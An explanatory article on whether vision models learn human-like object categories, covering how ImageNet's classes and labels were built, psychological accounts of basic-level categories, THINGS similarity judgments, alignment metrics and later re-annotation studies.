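# Human and machine visual categories: how dataset construction shapes what vision models learn

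## What it means for a model to share human visual categories

A vision model is a computer program that learns to recognise objects from photographs. Classically, researchers gather a large set of pictures, label each with a category such as "dog" or "chair", and run a procedure that adjusts millions of numbers inside the model until its answers match the labels. People instead learn categories over years of looking at things, handling them and hearing others talk about them, without a fixed list of permitted answers. Psychologists and computer scientists have therefore asked whether models and people group the same objects together and, where they do not, how much of the difference comes from the pictures and labels used in training.

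Much of this research uses ImageNet, a collection of photographs organised according to WordNet, a lexical database of English. Each WordNet entry, or synset, is a set of synonyms for one meaning, such as *car* and *automobile*. ImageNet-1k, the most used subset, has about 1.2 million images in 1,000 classes, each of which is one synset. The images came from search engines, and paid online annotators checked them.

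### The hypothesis and its three parts

*NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024), a survey of ways neuroscience might help make AI systems safe, argues that it would be quite surprising if the categories a model learns from ImageNet, or its internal representations, matched those of people. Nearly everything the model learns from is a product of human mental work, since lexicographers compiled WordNet over a decade and annotators judged the pictures. But the images are "far from representative samples of the visual diet of any individual", although the survey grants that ImageNet is far closer to human visual experience than the datasets before it. The passage argues for what to expect and reports no experiment of its own.

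The hypothesis combines three claims that could be true or false separately. The first is that the thousand classes are not the categories people use. The second is that even for an ordinary category such as *chair*, the pictures may differ from the chairs a person sees. The third is that the label on a picture may be wrong, or may be only one of several that fit. Mineault and colleagues state the first two claims explicitly. They come close to the third only when they recommend soft labels, which spread a picture's membership over several classes to express uncertainty. Separating the claims matters because each requires a different experiment. A researcher can keep the images and change the classes, keep the classes and replace the images, or keep both and correct the labels.

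ImageNet's thousand classes are plainly an odd selection. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine-learning textbook, calls them a "rather skewed subset" of the wider ImageNet hierarchy and says the reasons for the choice are not entirely clear. *THINGSplus*, which adds data to a rival image set, describes the selection of ImageNet's objects as more or less arbitrary. The standard example is dogs, which make up about a tenth of the list. Counts of the breeds range from 90 in Mineault and colleagues to 120 in Ahn, Zelinsky and Lupyan's *Use of superordinate labels yields more robust and human-like visual representations* (2021). Ahn and colleagues remark that such labels might suit the training of an expert on dog breeds, but that they give a semantic structure highly atypical of an average person.

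### What psychologists mean by natural categories

Calling a class list atypical assumes some account of a typical one. The usual account goes back to *Basic Objects in Natural Categories* (Rosch, Mervis and colleagues, 1976), which defines a category as a number of objects that people consider equivalent. Rosch and colleagues described categories as nested, so that every kitchen chair is a chair and every chair is furniture, and claimed that one level is privileged. They called this the basic level and gave *chair* and *car* as examples. Above it is the superordinate level, which includes *furniture* and *vehicle*, and below it is the subordinate level, which includes *kitchen chair* and *sports car*.

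Rosch and colleagues explained the basic level as a balance between two needs. Narrow categories let a person predict a great deal about an object from its name, while broad ones save effort by ignoring differences between objects, most of which do not matter for the purpose at hand. The basic level is the broadest level at which the members of a category still have many attributes in common. To make this more exact, Rosch and colleagues used cue validity, the probability that an object belongs to a category given that it has some attribute. A category's total cue validity is the sum of these values over all its attributes, so it is not itself a probability and can exceed 1. *Chair* has a higher total than *furniture*, whose members share few attributes, and *kitchen chair*, which shares most of its attributes with other chairs.

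The first experiment tested this by asking 200 students to write down attributes for 90 object names. Twenty students saw each name, and an attribute counted only if at least six of them listed it. *Furniture* had 3 such attributes. Tables, lamps and chairs, which are at the basic level, averaged 9.0, and subordinate kinds such as kitchen tables and floor lamps averaged 10.3. Most of the increase therefore came between *furniture* and the basic level. The contrast was sharper for bodily movements. When students described how they use each object, their descriptions of *furniture* shared one movement, compared with 11.7 at the basic level and 12.3 at the subordinate level.

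Based on earlier work by anthropologists, Rosch and colleagues had expected *maple*, *trout* and *sparrow* to be basic categories, but their students treated *tree*, *fish* and *bird* as basic instead. *Bird* already had 11 shared attributes, and moving down to particular birds raised the number only to 14.7. Rosch and colleagues wondered whether a specialist in fish would have answered differently. Tanaka and Taylor (1991) later compared people inside and outside their fields of expertise and found that, within their fields, experts used subordinate names as often as basic ones and sorted objects just as fast at both levels. The basic level therefore depends partly on what a person knows. Few people use a set of categories with over a hundred dog breeds, so anyone claiming that a model departs from "human" categories needs to specify which people they mean.

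Natural categories also have an internal structure that a list of names leaves out. Typicality is how good an example of its category an item seems. People consider a robin a better example of a bird than a penguin, though both are birds. Rosch and Mervis (1975) explained this by family resemblance, with the most typical members sharing the most attributes with other members of their category and the fewest with members of neighbouring ones. Graded membership concerns whether an item belongs to the category at all. People may hesitate or disagree over whether a bookend is furniture, and Epstein (1982), in *Mythological Character of Categorization Research in Psychology*, summarised the view of Rosch and her colleagues as being that many categories have at best fuzzy boundaries. A standard ImageNet training label records neither typicality nor graded membership, because it puts a picture wholly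 inside one class and wholly outside the other 999.

This psychology has opposing implications for the hypothesis. Rosch and colleagues held that categories are not arbitrary because attributes come in bundles. Things with feathers, for example, tend to have wings. If that is right, a model might learn the bundles even from a peculiar sample of photographs, as long as the bundles are still present in it, so an unrepresentative dataset would not necessarily produce categories unlike human ones. However, some of the bundles are hard to see. The students listed attributes for *musical instrument*, *fruit*, *tool*, *clothing*, *furniture* and *vehicle*, and a second group checked the lists. Seven of the ten attributes that remained concerned function. A model that learns only from photographs could therefore miss what tools have in common, even if the photographs were a perfect sample of someone's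 life.

A resemblance to human categories also does not show that a model found them by itself. *Cognitive Anthropomorphism of AI* (2020) points out that people design the classes used to train image classifiers, so any graded, human-like structure in the output may come from the training set. It argues that the same algorithms might learn quite unnatural categories just as easily. The dataset can therefore produce both similarities to human categories and differences from them, and measuring how much it contributes requires a controlled comparison.

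### How a trained network holds a category

A neural network turns each image into a list of numbers, called the image's representation or embedding. In the networks that Ahn and colleagues trained, the list had 1,568 entries, so each image was a point in a space of 1,568 dimensions. A final layer then computes one score per class, called a logit, by multiplying each entry by a weight for that class and adding up the products. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of these results. The class with the highest probability is the network's answer.

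In this sense, a category is a region of the space. The regions for *dog* and *cat* are separated by a decision boundary, the surface on which the two scores are equal. The space also represents categories through distances. Images of dogs may lie close together or far apart, and the cluster may lie near the cats or near the sofas. When psychologists ask people how similar two things are, the answers correspond to these distances.

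A model can classify images correctly without placing images of the same category close together. Suppose a model represents each image with two numbers, where the first separates dogs from cats and the second indicates whether the animal is outdoors. An outdoor dog is at (1, 10), an indoor dog at (1, −10) and an outdoor cat at (−1, 10). A boundary at zero on the first number classifies all three correctly, yet the outdoor dog is 2 units from the outdoor cat and 20 from the other dog. Ordinary training does little to correct this, because it penalises the network for giving too little probability to the right class, and the penalty is the same whether the missing probability went to a similar breed or to a fire engine.

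Ahn and colleagues trained a network on photographs from 30 everyday categories but gave it only 10 broad labels, such as *mammal* or *vehicle*. They then tried to recover the 30 categories from the network's representations. A linear classifier, which can draw new boundaries, identified 80 percent of test images correctly. Assigning each image to the category with the most similar average representation was correct for 66 percent. For a network trained on the 30 category names, the figures were 87 and 80 percent. Both networks' representations contained information about the 30 categories, but the distances between representations reflected much less of it in the network trained on broad labels.

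In *Human Alignment of Neural Network Representations*, Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022) compared many existing networks and found almost no correlation (0.099) between how accurately a network classifies ImageNet pictures and how well the distances between its image representations match human similarity judgments.

The distinction also limits what an odd class list can explain. *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues, 2018) compared people with networks trained on a thousand narrow classes. Because people asked to name a picture most naturally answer "dog", not "German shepherd", the experimenters grouped a subset of the ImageNet classes under 16 everyday names and added up the network's probabilities within each group, such as all the breeds under *dog*. Networks and people then scored about equally well on greyscale pictures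 and pictures with opponent colours, but the networks fell behind with noise, blur and most other distortions. A network with too many kinds of dog can therefore still answer "dog", so any damage from the class list is better sought in the distances.

### THINGS and its judgments

Studying distances requires a set of objects not chosen to suit a classifier, and a record of how people compare them. THINGS has become the standard source for both. *THINGS* (Hebart, Dickter and colleagues, 2019) began with a list of about 40,000 English words and two-word expressions that people had rated for concreteness. Keeping only highly rated nouns left 8,671. Removing items such as places, professions and synonyms by hand cut the list to 3,397, and sorting out words with the same or several meanings cut it to 3,228.

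Hebart and colleagues used a naming test to make the final selection of concepts. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, saw a photograph for each concept and typed in what it showed. The researchers dropped 1,374 concepts that failed the test. For 706 of these, people had used a broader word, such as "bird" for a blue jay; for 630, their answers were inconsistent; and for 38, they had named a whole object instead of the part in question. This left 1,854 concepts, with at least 12 photographs of each and 26,107 photographs in all.

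The THINGS concept list differs considerably from ImageNet-1k's. Only about 11 percent of THINGS concepts are animate, even counting people and body parts. Of ImageNet-1k's 1,000 classes, 334 overlap with THINGS concepts and 212 are narrower kinds of a THINGS concept. Hebart and colleagues selected concepts by whether people use the word in everyday naming, without restricting them to the basic level. *Disentangling objects' contextual associations from perceptual and conceptual attributes* is therefore not quite accurate in describing them as basic-level categories.

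THINGS addresses the concern about the class list better than the concern about the images. Its photographs came largely from Google Images, Bing, Flickr and eBay, with 1,165 from ImageNet itself, and the researchers preferred sharp, well-lit pictures with the object in the centre. Like ImageNet's images, they are not a representative sample of what people see in daily life.

The similarity judgments come from an odd-one-out task, in which a participant sees pictures of three different objects and picks the one least like the other two. This avoids rating scales, which different people might use differently. *Revealing the multidimensional mental representations of natural objects underlying human similarity judgments* (Hebart, Zheng and colleagues, 2020) introduced the first large set, with 1.46 million answers from 5,301 workers. *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets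 for investigating object representations* (Hebart, Contier and colleagues, 2023) extended it to 4.70 million answers from 12,340 participants. The 1,854 objects form 1.06 billion possible triplets, so even the larger set covers only a small fraction of them. To estimate the rest, researchers fit a statistical model that gives each object a position on a few dozen dimensions, such as how colourful or how animal-related it is, and predicts the choices from those positions.

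These judgments use one photograph per concept, so an unusual photograph can make the concept itself seem unusual. They also measure similarity, which is related to category membership but not identical to it. *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* reports that object positions fitted to the judgments also predict how people categorise objects and which members of a category they find typical. This is a good reason to use the odd-one-out task to study categories.

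### Measuring agreement

Representational alignment is the degree to which two systems, here people and models, agree on which items are similar. It differs from the alignment of an AI system's goals with human values. A system could group objects exactly as people do and still pursue goals that nobody wants, so a good score on a similarity test is not evidence of good goals. Mineault and colleagues see a link between the two kinds of alignment, because a system that perceives the world differently from people may misread an instruction in an unfamiliar situation.

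Most measures of representational alignment begin with cosine similarity. For the representations x and y of two images,

cosine(x, y) = (x · y) / (‖x‖ ‖y‖)

where x · y is the sum of the products of matching entries and ‖x‖ is the length of x. The result is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposed. The lengths drop out. In the toy space above, the outdoor dog has a cosine of 0.98 with the outdoor cat and −0.98 with the indoor dog.

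Muttenthaler and colleagues test a model on the odd-one-out task by computing the cosine similarity for each of the three pairs of images in a triplet. The image outside the most similar pair is the model's odd one out. Odd-one-out accuracy is the share of triplets on which this choice matches the human one. Random guessing would give an accuracy of one third. Suppose a model's similarities are 0.8 for a cat and a dog, 0.2 for the cat and a candelabra, and 0.1 for the dog and the candelabra. The model picks the candelabra, as nearly everyone would, so the triplet counts as a match.

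The softmax function also gives a probability for each choice. Here *e* to the power of 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1 is 2.23, 1.22 and 1.11, which add up to about 4.55. The probability that cat and dog are the closest pair is therefore 2.23 / 4.55, or only about 0.49, even though the answer is obvious. It is low mostly because cosines are limited to the range from −1 to 1. Even a pair at 1 with both others at −1 would have a probability of only 0.79. This doesn't affect accuracy, which depends only on which pair comes first. The probabilities matter when researchers adjust a model's representations to fit human answers, since the adjustment works by raising the probability of the pair that people chose.

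People do not agree on every triplet. If 15 out of 25 people choose the knife from a knife, a table and a candelabra, no fixed answer can match more than 60 percent of their choices. The noise ceiling is the best score any model could reach given such disagreement. For the first THINGS judgments, researchers collected 25 answers to each of 1,000 random triplets and estimated a ceiling of 67.22 percent, give or take about one point. Model scores should be compared with both this ceiling and the 33 percent expected from guessing. A model with 50 percent accuracy is about halfway between them.

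Much of the disagreement seems to come from stable differences between individuals rather than random noise. In their larger dataset, Hebart and colleagues again found ceilings of about 68 percent when they compared different people, but 86 percent when they gave the same person the same triplet twice. The 86 percent figure is an upper limit, since the repeat came after only 16 to 20 other triplets and participants may have remembered their answer. The "human" judgments that models are meant to match are an average, and a particular person may consistently differ from that average.

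Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares whole tables of similarities instead of single choices. Its human half can come from triplets. *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* defines the similarity of two images as the probability that people keep them together across many different third images. *From photos to sketches* computes it by counting: of all the trials that showed objects x and y with some third object, in what share did people reject the third? The model's half comes from its representations. RSA then correlates the two tables, often by rank, so that only the order of the pairs matters and not the size of the numbers. Four objects form six pairs, and with invented values for people and a model the tables might look like this:

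| Pair | People | Rank | Model | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat–dog | 0.90 | 1 | 0.80 | 1 |
| table–candelabra | 0.60 | 2 | 0.30 | 4 |
| dog–table | 0.20 | 3 | 0.50 | 2 |
| cat–table | 0.15 | 4 | 0.40 | 3 |
| cat–candelabra | 0.10 | 5 | 0.20 | 5 |
| dog–candelabra | 0.05 | 6 | 0.10 | 6 |

The ranks differ by 2 for table–candelabra and by 1 for each of dog–table and cat–table, so the squared differences add up to 6. Spearman's formula for n pairs, 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences) / (n(n² − 1)), gives 1 − 36/210, or about 0.83. Real tables are much larger. The one in *Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Outperform Feature-Based But Not Categorical Models* covers all 4,186 pairs of 92 images and averages the judgments of 16 people.

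The same six numbers that give a high correlation of 0.83 give only 50 percent accuracy in the odd-one-out task. Four objects form four triplets, and people and the model agree on the two that contain both the cat and the dog. In the other two, which pair one animal with the table and the candelabra, people choose the animal as the odd one out and the model chooses the candelabra. The model has grouped the table with the pets instead of the household objects. In RSA, this puts three pairs slightly out of order, but in the odd-one-out task it causes an error in every triplet where the table's placement decides the answer.

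## How ImageNet was collected, and what re-annotation found

Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014) describe in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* how they built ImageNet-1k for an annual object recognition competition. Each step, from choosing a thousand synsets to having annotators do the final check, affected what concept of a category a model could learn from the dataset.

### From dictionary entries to a thousand classes

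ImageNet's creators started from WordNet, so they did not have to separate the meanings of words themselves. WordNet has different synsets for crane the bird and crane the machine, and both became classes in ImageNet-1k. By August 2014 the full ImageNet had 14.2 million images for 21,841 synsets, or about 650 per synset.

The drawback is that each category then depends on a dictionary definition that wasn't written for sorting photographs. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2024) gives several examples. WordNet defines a tabby as a cat with a grey or tawny coat "mottled with black" and a tiger cat as a cat with a striped coat, and many cats fit both definitions. WordNet's definitions of *laptop* and *notebook* also overlap, and people now use the two words interchangeably. ImageNet-1k nevertheless treats each pair as two mutually exclusive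 classes.

Some WordNet meanings cannot be shown in a photograph. In *Towards Fairer Datasets* (2020), Yang and colleagues, who included some of ImageNet's creators, examined the 2,832 categories of people in the full ImageNet. They judged 1,593 of them potentially offensive and found that only 158 of the remaining 1,239 were visual. A photograph cannot show whether someone is a philanthropist, for example, so a model trained on that class can learn only what the pictures happen to share, such as suits or podiums. ImageNet-1k mostly avoids this problem because it has very few classes of people, including *groom* and *ballplayer*.

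Russakovsky and colleagues chose the thousand classes over three years. For the first competition, in 2010, they drew synsets at random and removed the obscure ones by hand. In 2011 they added a task that required algorithms to locate objects, and they replaced 321 classes, including some, such as *New Zealand beach*, that are hard to draw a box around. In 2012 they replaced another 90, and the list has stayed the same since. Apart from removing obscure synsets, the procedure did not favour the categories that people use most.

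The team also required that no class be an ancestor of another in the hierarchy, so a list that includes *whippet* cannot include *dog*. The team therefore had to choose how specific the classes would be in each part of the hierarchy, and for dogs it chose classes much more specific than the names most people use. The rule prevents overlap only where WordNet records the relation between two classes. Kisel and colleagues point out that both the Indian and the African elephant are also instances of the class *tusker*, that a *bathtub* is also a *tub*, and that most computer keyboards have a *space bar*, which is a separate class.

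In 2013 the same team chose classes much closer to Rosch's basic level for a different task. Annotators had to mark every object in a picture, so the team wanted categories that people could easily identify. It started with the thousand classes and dropped those whose objects usually fill most of the image, along with others that suited the task badly. It then merged the remaining 494 into 200 mostly basic-level categories. Bird species, for instance, all became *bird*. The organisers therefore knew that the thousand classes were often narrower than everyday names, and they had a use for the narrower classes.

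### The number of dog breeds

Sources disagree about how many dog breeds the list contains. Russakovsky and colleagues swapped in 90 classes for 2012, all of them dog breeds, and the finished list has 120. The count of 90 in Mineault and colleagues therefore matches the number of breeds added that year, while Ahn and colleagues give the total. ImageNet (2012) gave the same total when it announced a separate contest on "120 dog sub-classes".

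Even the count of 120 depends slightly on what counts as a dog. The 2012 dog contest results put online by ISI, a University of Tokyo laboratory, include the African hunting dog, a wild species rather than a breed. Some sources give 118, perhaps because they leave out such wild animals. *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Difference Space* (2024) counts 126 dog-related classes. For practical purposes the count is 120, or 12 percent of the list.

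The most conspicuous oddity of the class list is its dogs, which Russakovsky and colleagues added deliberately so that the competition could test algorithms on finer distinctions.

A small experiment in the same paper shows how far the list is from ordinary human categories. Russakovsky and colleagues measured human accuracy with two annotators who had practised, because untrained annotators found the task extremely difficult and often overlooked the right class, not knowing it existed. Each could give up to five labels per image, and an answer counted as correct if any of them matched. The first practised on 500 images and then had an error rate of 5.1 percent on 1,500 test images, compared with 6.8 percent for GoogLeNet, the winning model of 2014. The second practised on only 100 images and had an error rate of 12.0 percent on a smaller sample.

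The first annotator and GoogLeNet also made different kinds of errors. Fine distinctions, such as those between breeds of dog or species of bird, accounted for 37 percent of the annotator's errors but only 7 percent of GoogLeNet's. Another 24 percent of the annotator's errors came from not thinking of the right class. GoogLeNet could not make this mistake because it scores every class for every image. In some respects, then, a model in 2014 was already better at using the thousand classes than a person who had studied them. However, two annotators are too few to generalize from.

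### What the search engines returned

For each synset, the team queried several search engines with all its synonyms. Each engine returned at most a few hundred to a thousand images per query, so the team also searched for the synset's name followed by a word from a parent synset, if that word appeared in the synset's definition. WordNet describes a whippet as a small slender dog of greyhound type, so they searched for "whippet dog" and "whippet greyhound" as well as "whippet". They then translated the queries into other languages, including Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian.

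Search engines match words, so a search can mix up meanings that WordNet separates. "Tiger cat" is also a common name for several small wild cats of Central and South America, which have a different synset in WordNet. Kisel and colleagues found such wild cats in ImageNet's *tiger cat* class, along with many tigers. To estimate the proportions, they classified the training images with OpenCLIP, a model trained on captioned images. It labelled 57.2 percent of them as tabbies, 23.8 percent as tigers and only 6.9 percent as tiger cats. OpenCLIP also makes mistakes, and its split between tabbies and tiger cats is nearly meaningless because their definitions overlap. Its estimate for tigers is more credible, because it labelled 99.2 percent of the images in ImageNet's separate *tiger* class as tigers.

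The original meaning can also disappear completely. In WordNet, a *sunglass* is a convex lens for starting fires with the sun's rays, but ImageNet's *sunglass* and *sunglasses* classes both contain sunglasses. Each class was filled with pictures of whatever objects share its name on the internet. This is more systematic than random labelling errors, which would have scattered some wrong pictures over every class.

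The search step also determined each image's label before any person had seen the image. If an image turned up in a search for whippets, later steps could keep it as a whippet or discard it, but they could not move it to another class.

The team collected the validation and test images with the original method, up to three years after the training images, but the same searches did not always return the same category. Kisel and colleagues report that the training images for *canoe* show mostly canoes, along with many kayaks and other boats, whereas the validation images show only kayaks. A model that has learned what a canoe is could therefore score badly on this class. In the *planetarium* class, 34 of the 50 validation images show a single building in Buenos Aires. Researchers who later rebuilt the test set as ImageNetV2 had to deal with subtler differences of the same kind.

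### Asking annotators to confirm a label

The last step was to filter the search results. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk saw the definition of one class, a link to its Wikipedia page and a grid of candidate images, and they selected every image that contained an object of that class. To keep the pictures varied, the team encouraged them to select images regardless of clutter, occlusion or the number of objects. In this kind of task, known as label validation, a worker decides whether a picture contains a whippet, for example, but doesn't choose a label for it or know what the other 999 classes are.

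Several workers judged each image, and the number of votes varied by class. Russakovsky and colleagues note that five people might be needed for a good consensus on Burmese cats, while far fewer are enough for cats in general. They therefore asked at least ten workers to judge an initial sample of images from each class and used the results to estimate how likely an image was to belong to the class, given its votes. For each remaining image, they collected votes until this estimate reached a fixed threshold.

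This step removes graded membership from the labels. An image that every worker accepted gets the same label as one that barely passed the threshold, and an image that divided the workers is probably absent. The divided cases would show where people think a category ends, but a network trained on ImageNet receives few of them and no record of the votes.

Russakovsky and colleagues reported that 99.7 percent of labels were correct. An independent group had checked images from 80 synsets in the mammal and vehicle branches of the full ImageNet, and the team itself found 5 errors in 1,500 test images from the competition. They acknowledged that the remaining errors came mainly from narrow classes, such as bird species, which non-expert workers could not tell apart.

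The figure is limited evidence that the labels describe the images well, because the workers only had to decide whether the named object was present. Kisel and colleagues show a picture from the *mouse* class (the computer kind) in which objects from at least 11 other classes are visible, including a monitor, a printer and a desk. The label *mouse* is correct, but it gives a model very little information about what a person would say the picture shows.

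### Letting people choose between labels

In *From ImageNet to Image Classification*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2020) studied how much the yes-or-no question affected the labels, using 10,000 validation images, ten from each class. They wanted annotators to compare possible labels, but nobody can choose sensibly from a list of a thousand, so they first shortened the list for each image. They combined each of ten models' five most likely labels with the official one, which gave about 14 different labels per image.

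Annotators then repeated ImageNet's own procedure for each of these labels. Nine people judged each grid of 48 images, selecting those that contained the named object. Usually fewer than five labels per image had a high selection frequency, which is the share of annotators who accept a label for an image. For 6,761 images, at least one other label was a strong alternative to the official one. In a new task for these images, nine annotators saw the best candidate labels side by side, marked one label for each distinct object and indicated the main object.

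The results show that a single label often omits other objects in the image. Of the 10,000 images, 2,156 contained objects from more than one class. In 650 of these, about 30%, most annotators chose a main object that did not match the official label.

The yes-or-no question was also a weak filter. For nearly 40 percent of all images, annotators accepted some other label at least as often as the official one, and for more than 70 percent they accepted another label at least half as often. Pictures with several objects account for only part of this. Even when annotators saw a single object, they sometimes accepted as many as ten labels for it. They chose far fewer when the labels appeared side by side, so the question caused much of the confusion, not ignorance. An annotator who doesn't know that ImageNet-1k has 24 breeds of terrier has little reason to say no when shown a shaggy terrier and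 told that a Lhasa apso is a terrier with a long, heavy coat.

The 40 percent figure may be somewhat too high. Every image in ImageNet had already passed a vote on its official label, and images that passed by chance would tend to do worse in a second vote. The rival labels had not been selected by an earlier vote, so they would show no such drop. Tsipras and colleagues recognised this bias and repeated the analysis with five annotators per image instead of nine, which should have made the bias larger, but the results hardly changed. The rival labels were also hard to reject because they came from the predictions of trained models. The finding therefore shows that the filter often fails to exclude plausible alternatives, not that 40 percent of the official labels are wrong.

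If annotators accept most plausible labels, the searches must have largely determined how well similar classes were separated. Tsipras and colleagues found support for this in pairs of classes where annotators regularly accepted both labels for images of either class. Models could still distinguish some of these pairs, but on others even the best models of 2020 had an accuracy below 40 percent and did little better than chance at choosing between the two classes. Annotators filtered both groups equally weakly, so the searches probably returned more clearly different pictures for the pairs that models could distinguish. For *laptop* and *notebook*, the instructions could not have helped annotators much, because the Wikipedia links they received for the two classes overlapped.

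### The pickelhaube and the military uniform

The 650 images where annotators disagree with the official label about the main object help test what models learn. A model that chose the main object as people do would usually not give the official label for these images. But Tsipras and colleagues found that models gave it much more often than they would by picking one of the objects at random.

One of their examples is *pickelhaube*, the spiked helmet once worn by Prussian soldiers. Pictures of the helmet often show a soldier wearing it, and annotators tend to name the *military uniform*, also an ImageNet class, as the main object, while models answer *pickelhaube*. Tsipras and colleagues suggest that the models exploit a regularity in the dataset. Uniforms are common in pictures labelled *pickelhaube*, but these helmets are rare in pictures labelled *military uniform*. A picture with both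 is therefore almost certain to be labelled *pickelhaube*, and a model that learns this will match the label even though the uniform takes up more of the picture.

A model can exploit this regularity in at least two ways. It might recognise helmets and uniforms much as people do and have learned which of the two to name. The difference from people would then be a convention about answering, which the weights of the final layer could encode, and hardly a difference in concepts. Alternatively, the uniform may have become part of the model's concept of the helmet, which would be a real difference in concepts. In that case a uniform without a helmet would raise the score for *pickelhaube*, and a helmet on a museum shelf would be harder to recognise. Tsipras and colleagues did not edit the pictures to remove one object or the other, so their results fit both explanations.

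The same study contains evidence that points the other way. Tsipras and colleagues asked annotators to judge the models' predictions, and the more accurate a model was on ImageNet, the more often people accepted its answers. More frequent matches with the official label could not fully explain this improvement, so the models' wrong answers must have become more reasonable too. Annotators accepted the predictions of the best models of 2020 almost as often as the official labels. On images with several objects, accuracy fell by more than 10 percent when only the official label counted, but the drop nearly disappeared when the label of any object in the image counted as correct.

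People and models made similar mistakes. Tsipras and colleagues sorted the thousand classes into 11 broad groups, such as dogs, vehicles and clothing, and compared human answers with those of ResNet-50, a widely used network. Both tended to confuse groups whose objects often appear in the same picture. Within the groups, people made more mistakes than the network, especially with dog breeds.

This is good evidence that models trained on ImageNet's labels can still give answers people find sensible. But the annotators were not experts and would accept either answer if they could not tell two breeds apart. Tsipras and colleagues warn that such judgments may no longer show whether further gains in accuracy are real. We also can't tell from an acceptable label which other images a model treats as similar, so this result is compatible with Muttenthaler and colleagues' finding that ImageNet accuracy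 barely correlates with agreement with people on similarity.

### Where the labels stand now

Later re-annotations have tried to replace the official labels as well as criticise them. In *Are we done with ImageNet?*, also from 2020, Beyer and colleagues relabelled the full validation set and allowed several labels per image. They found that recent models had improved much less when scored on the new labels than on the official ones. This qualifies the encouraging result from Tsipras and colleagues. Models had been getting better at naming objects, but some of their apparent progress came from matching the peculiarities of ImageNet's labels.

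ImageNet's labels are especially unreliable for wild animals, because few people can identify the species. In *Bugs in the Data* (2022), Luccioni and Rolnick worked with ecologists to check all 13,450 validation images in the 269 classes of wild animals. They found that 12 percent of the images had the wrong label, and that in some classes more than 90 percent did. Many classes were poorly defined or overlapped with others. Both the choice of animals and the pictures also had geographical and cultural biases, which correcting the labels would not remove.

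These corrections do not always agree. Kisel and colleagues compared four earlier re-annotations and found that about 57 percent of the validation images had been reviewed by more than one of them. Only 33 percent of the validation set had received identical labels from every study that reviewed the image. Where the studies agreed, they confirmed the official label nearly 94 percent of the time. The studies were more likely to agree on easy images, so the official labels are probably less accurate overall.

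The most thorough attempt so far is *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026). Volkov, Kisel and colleagues trained seven annotators, who labeled all 50,000 validation images from scratch. Reversing the original order of work, the annotators first looked through the images in a group of related classes, consulted sources such as the wildlife site iNaturalist, and wrote a definition of each class. They then labeled individual images, drawing a box around each object, with optional suggestions from several models.

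| New annotation | Images | Share |
|---|---|---|
| One label, same as the official one | 28,685 | 57.4% |
| One label, different from the official one | 2,763 | 5.5% |
| Several labels, including the official one | 15,279 | 30.6% |
| Several labels, without the official one | 1,387 | 2.8% |
| No object from any of the 1,000 classes | 1,886 | 3.8% |

The official label is wrong in the second, fourth and fifth rows, which together make up about 12 percent of the images. That is about forty times the error rate implied by the 99.7 percent figure. The earlier figure came from different images, but the methods probably explain most of the gap. One image labeled *Saharan horned viper* shows a sidewinder. The two snakes look nearly identical to non-specialists, and Volkov and colleagues confirmed the species only by tracing the photograph to a biologist in Utah. Someone who only checks whether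 the official label looks right will miss an error like this.

The 12 percent also depends on how Volkov and colleagues defined the classes. When the pictures in a class did not fit its name, they preferred to change the name and keep the pictures. WordNet's *ear*, for example, means the grain-bearing spike of a cereal plant, but nearly all the images show corn. The new labels therefore describe the categories ImageNet actually contains, including some that nobody planned. The error rate would presumably be higher if measured against the original WordNet definitions.

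The share of images with several labels is even more sensitive to the instructions. Volkov and colleagues found 33.3 percent, compared with 14.9 percent for Beyer and colleagues and 21.6 percent for Tsipras and colleagues. They attribute the difference to their original plan of labelling every visible object. They dropped this plan when annotators began to find objects a few dozen pixels wide, because the answer then depended on how hard someone looked, and switched to labelling what a person notices immediately. The number of objects people find in a picture thus depends partly on attention, and more labelling will not produce a single correct count.

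The new labels also have limits. All seven annotators have a European background, and none is an expert on the difficult animal classes. A second round of checking was still under way at publication, but Volkov and colleagues expect it to lead to only minor changes.

### From flawed labels to flawed concepts

Labeling errors affect a model's concepts only if the model learns them, and some evidence suggests that models do. Volkov and colleagues scored a range of models on both the official and the corrected labels. EVA-02, the strongest of the models trained on ImageNet's labels, had almost the same accuracy on both, at about 91 percent. GPT-5.4, a general-purpose text-and-image model, scored 72.5 percent on the official labels and 77.6 percent on the corrected ones. On the 2,763 images whose single official label is wrong, GPT-5.4 gave the corrected label 46 percent of the time and EVA-02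 only 36 percent, although EVA-02 was far more accurate overall.

EVA-02 seems to have learned some of ImageNet's mistakes along with its categories. But the comparison isn't entirely fair. During the second round of checking, annotators could see suggestions from general-purpose models similar to GPT-5.4, and Volkov and colleagues acknowledge that these may have influenced the annotators' decisions. The two models also differ in much more than their exposure to ImageNet's labels.

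Many wrong labels may do little damage to a model's answers, as the tigers in the *tiger cat* class illustrate. If *tiger* and *tiger cat* each have 1,300 training images, the most that any class has, then by OpenCLIP's estimates about 1,290 pictures of tigers are labeled *tiger* and about 310 are labeled *tiger cat*. A network that learned these proportions exactly would give a picture of a tiger a probability of 1,290 / 1,600, or about 0.81, for *tiger* and 0.19 for *tiger cat*, so its answer would still be correct.

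The effect on distances in the network's representation is harder to predict. The mislabelled tigers might move tigers in general closer to domestic cats. People also consider tigers and cats similar, so the error could conceivably make the network's similarities more like theirs. The two sunglasses classes have the opposite effect. Training penalises the network for treating their pictures as the same kind of thing, which rewards it for finding any accidental difference between the two sets of search results and so learning a distinction that no person makes. An audit would count both cases as labelling errors, although they could push a model's concepts in opposite directions.

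Volkov and colleagues also ran a test relevant to the pickelhaube problem. They cropped the validation images so that each crop contained exactly one annotated object, with as much of its surroundings as possible. EVA-02's accuracy fell from 91.4 percent on whole images to 77.8 percent on the crops, and that of Gemma 4, another general-purpose model, fell from 75.4 to 65.8 percent. Both models may therefore rely on neighbouring objects, but the drop also reflects crops of small background objects that a model could ignore when given the whole image.

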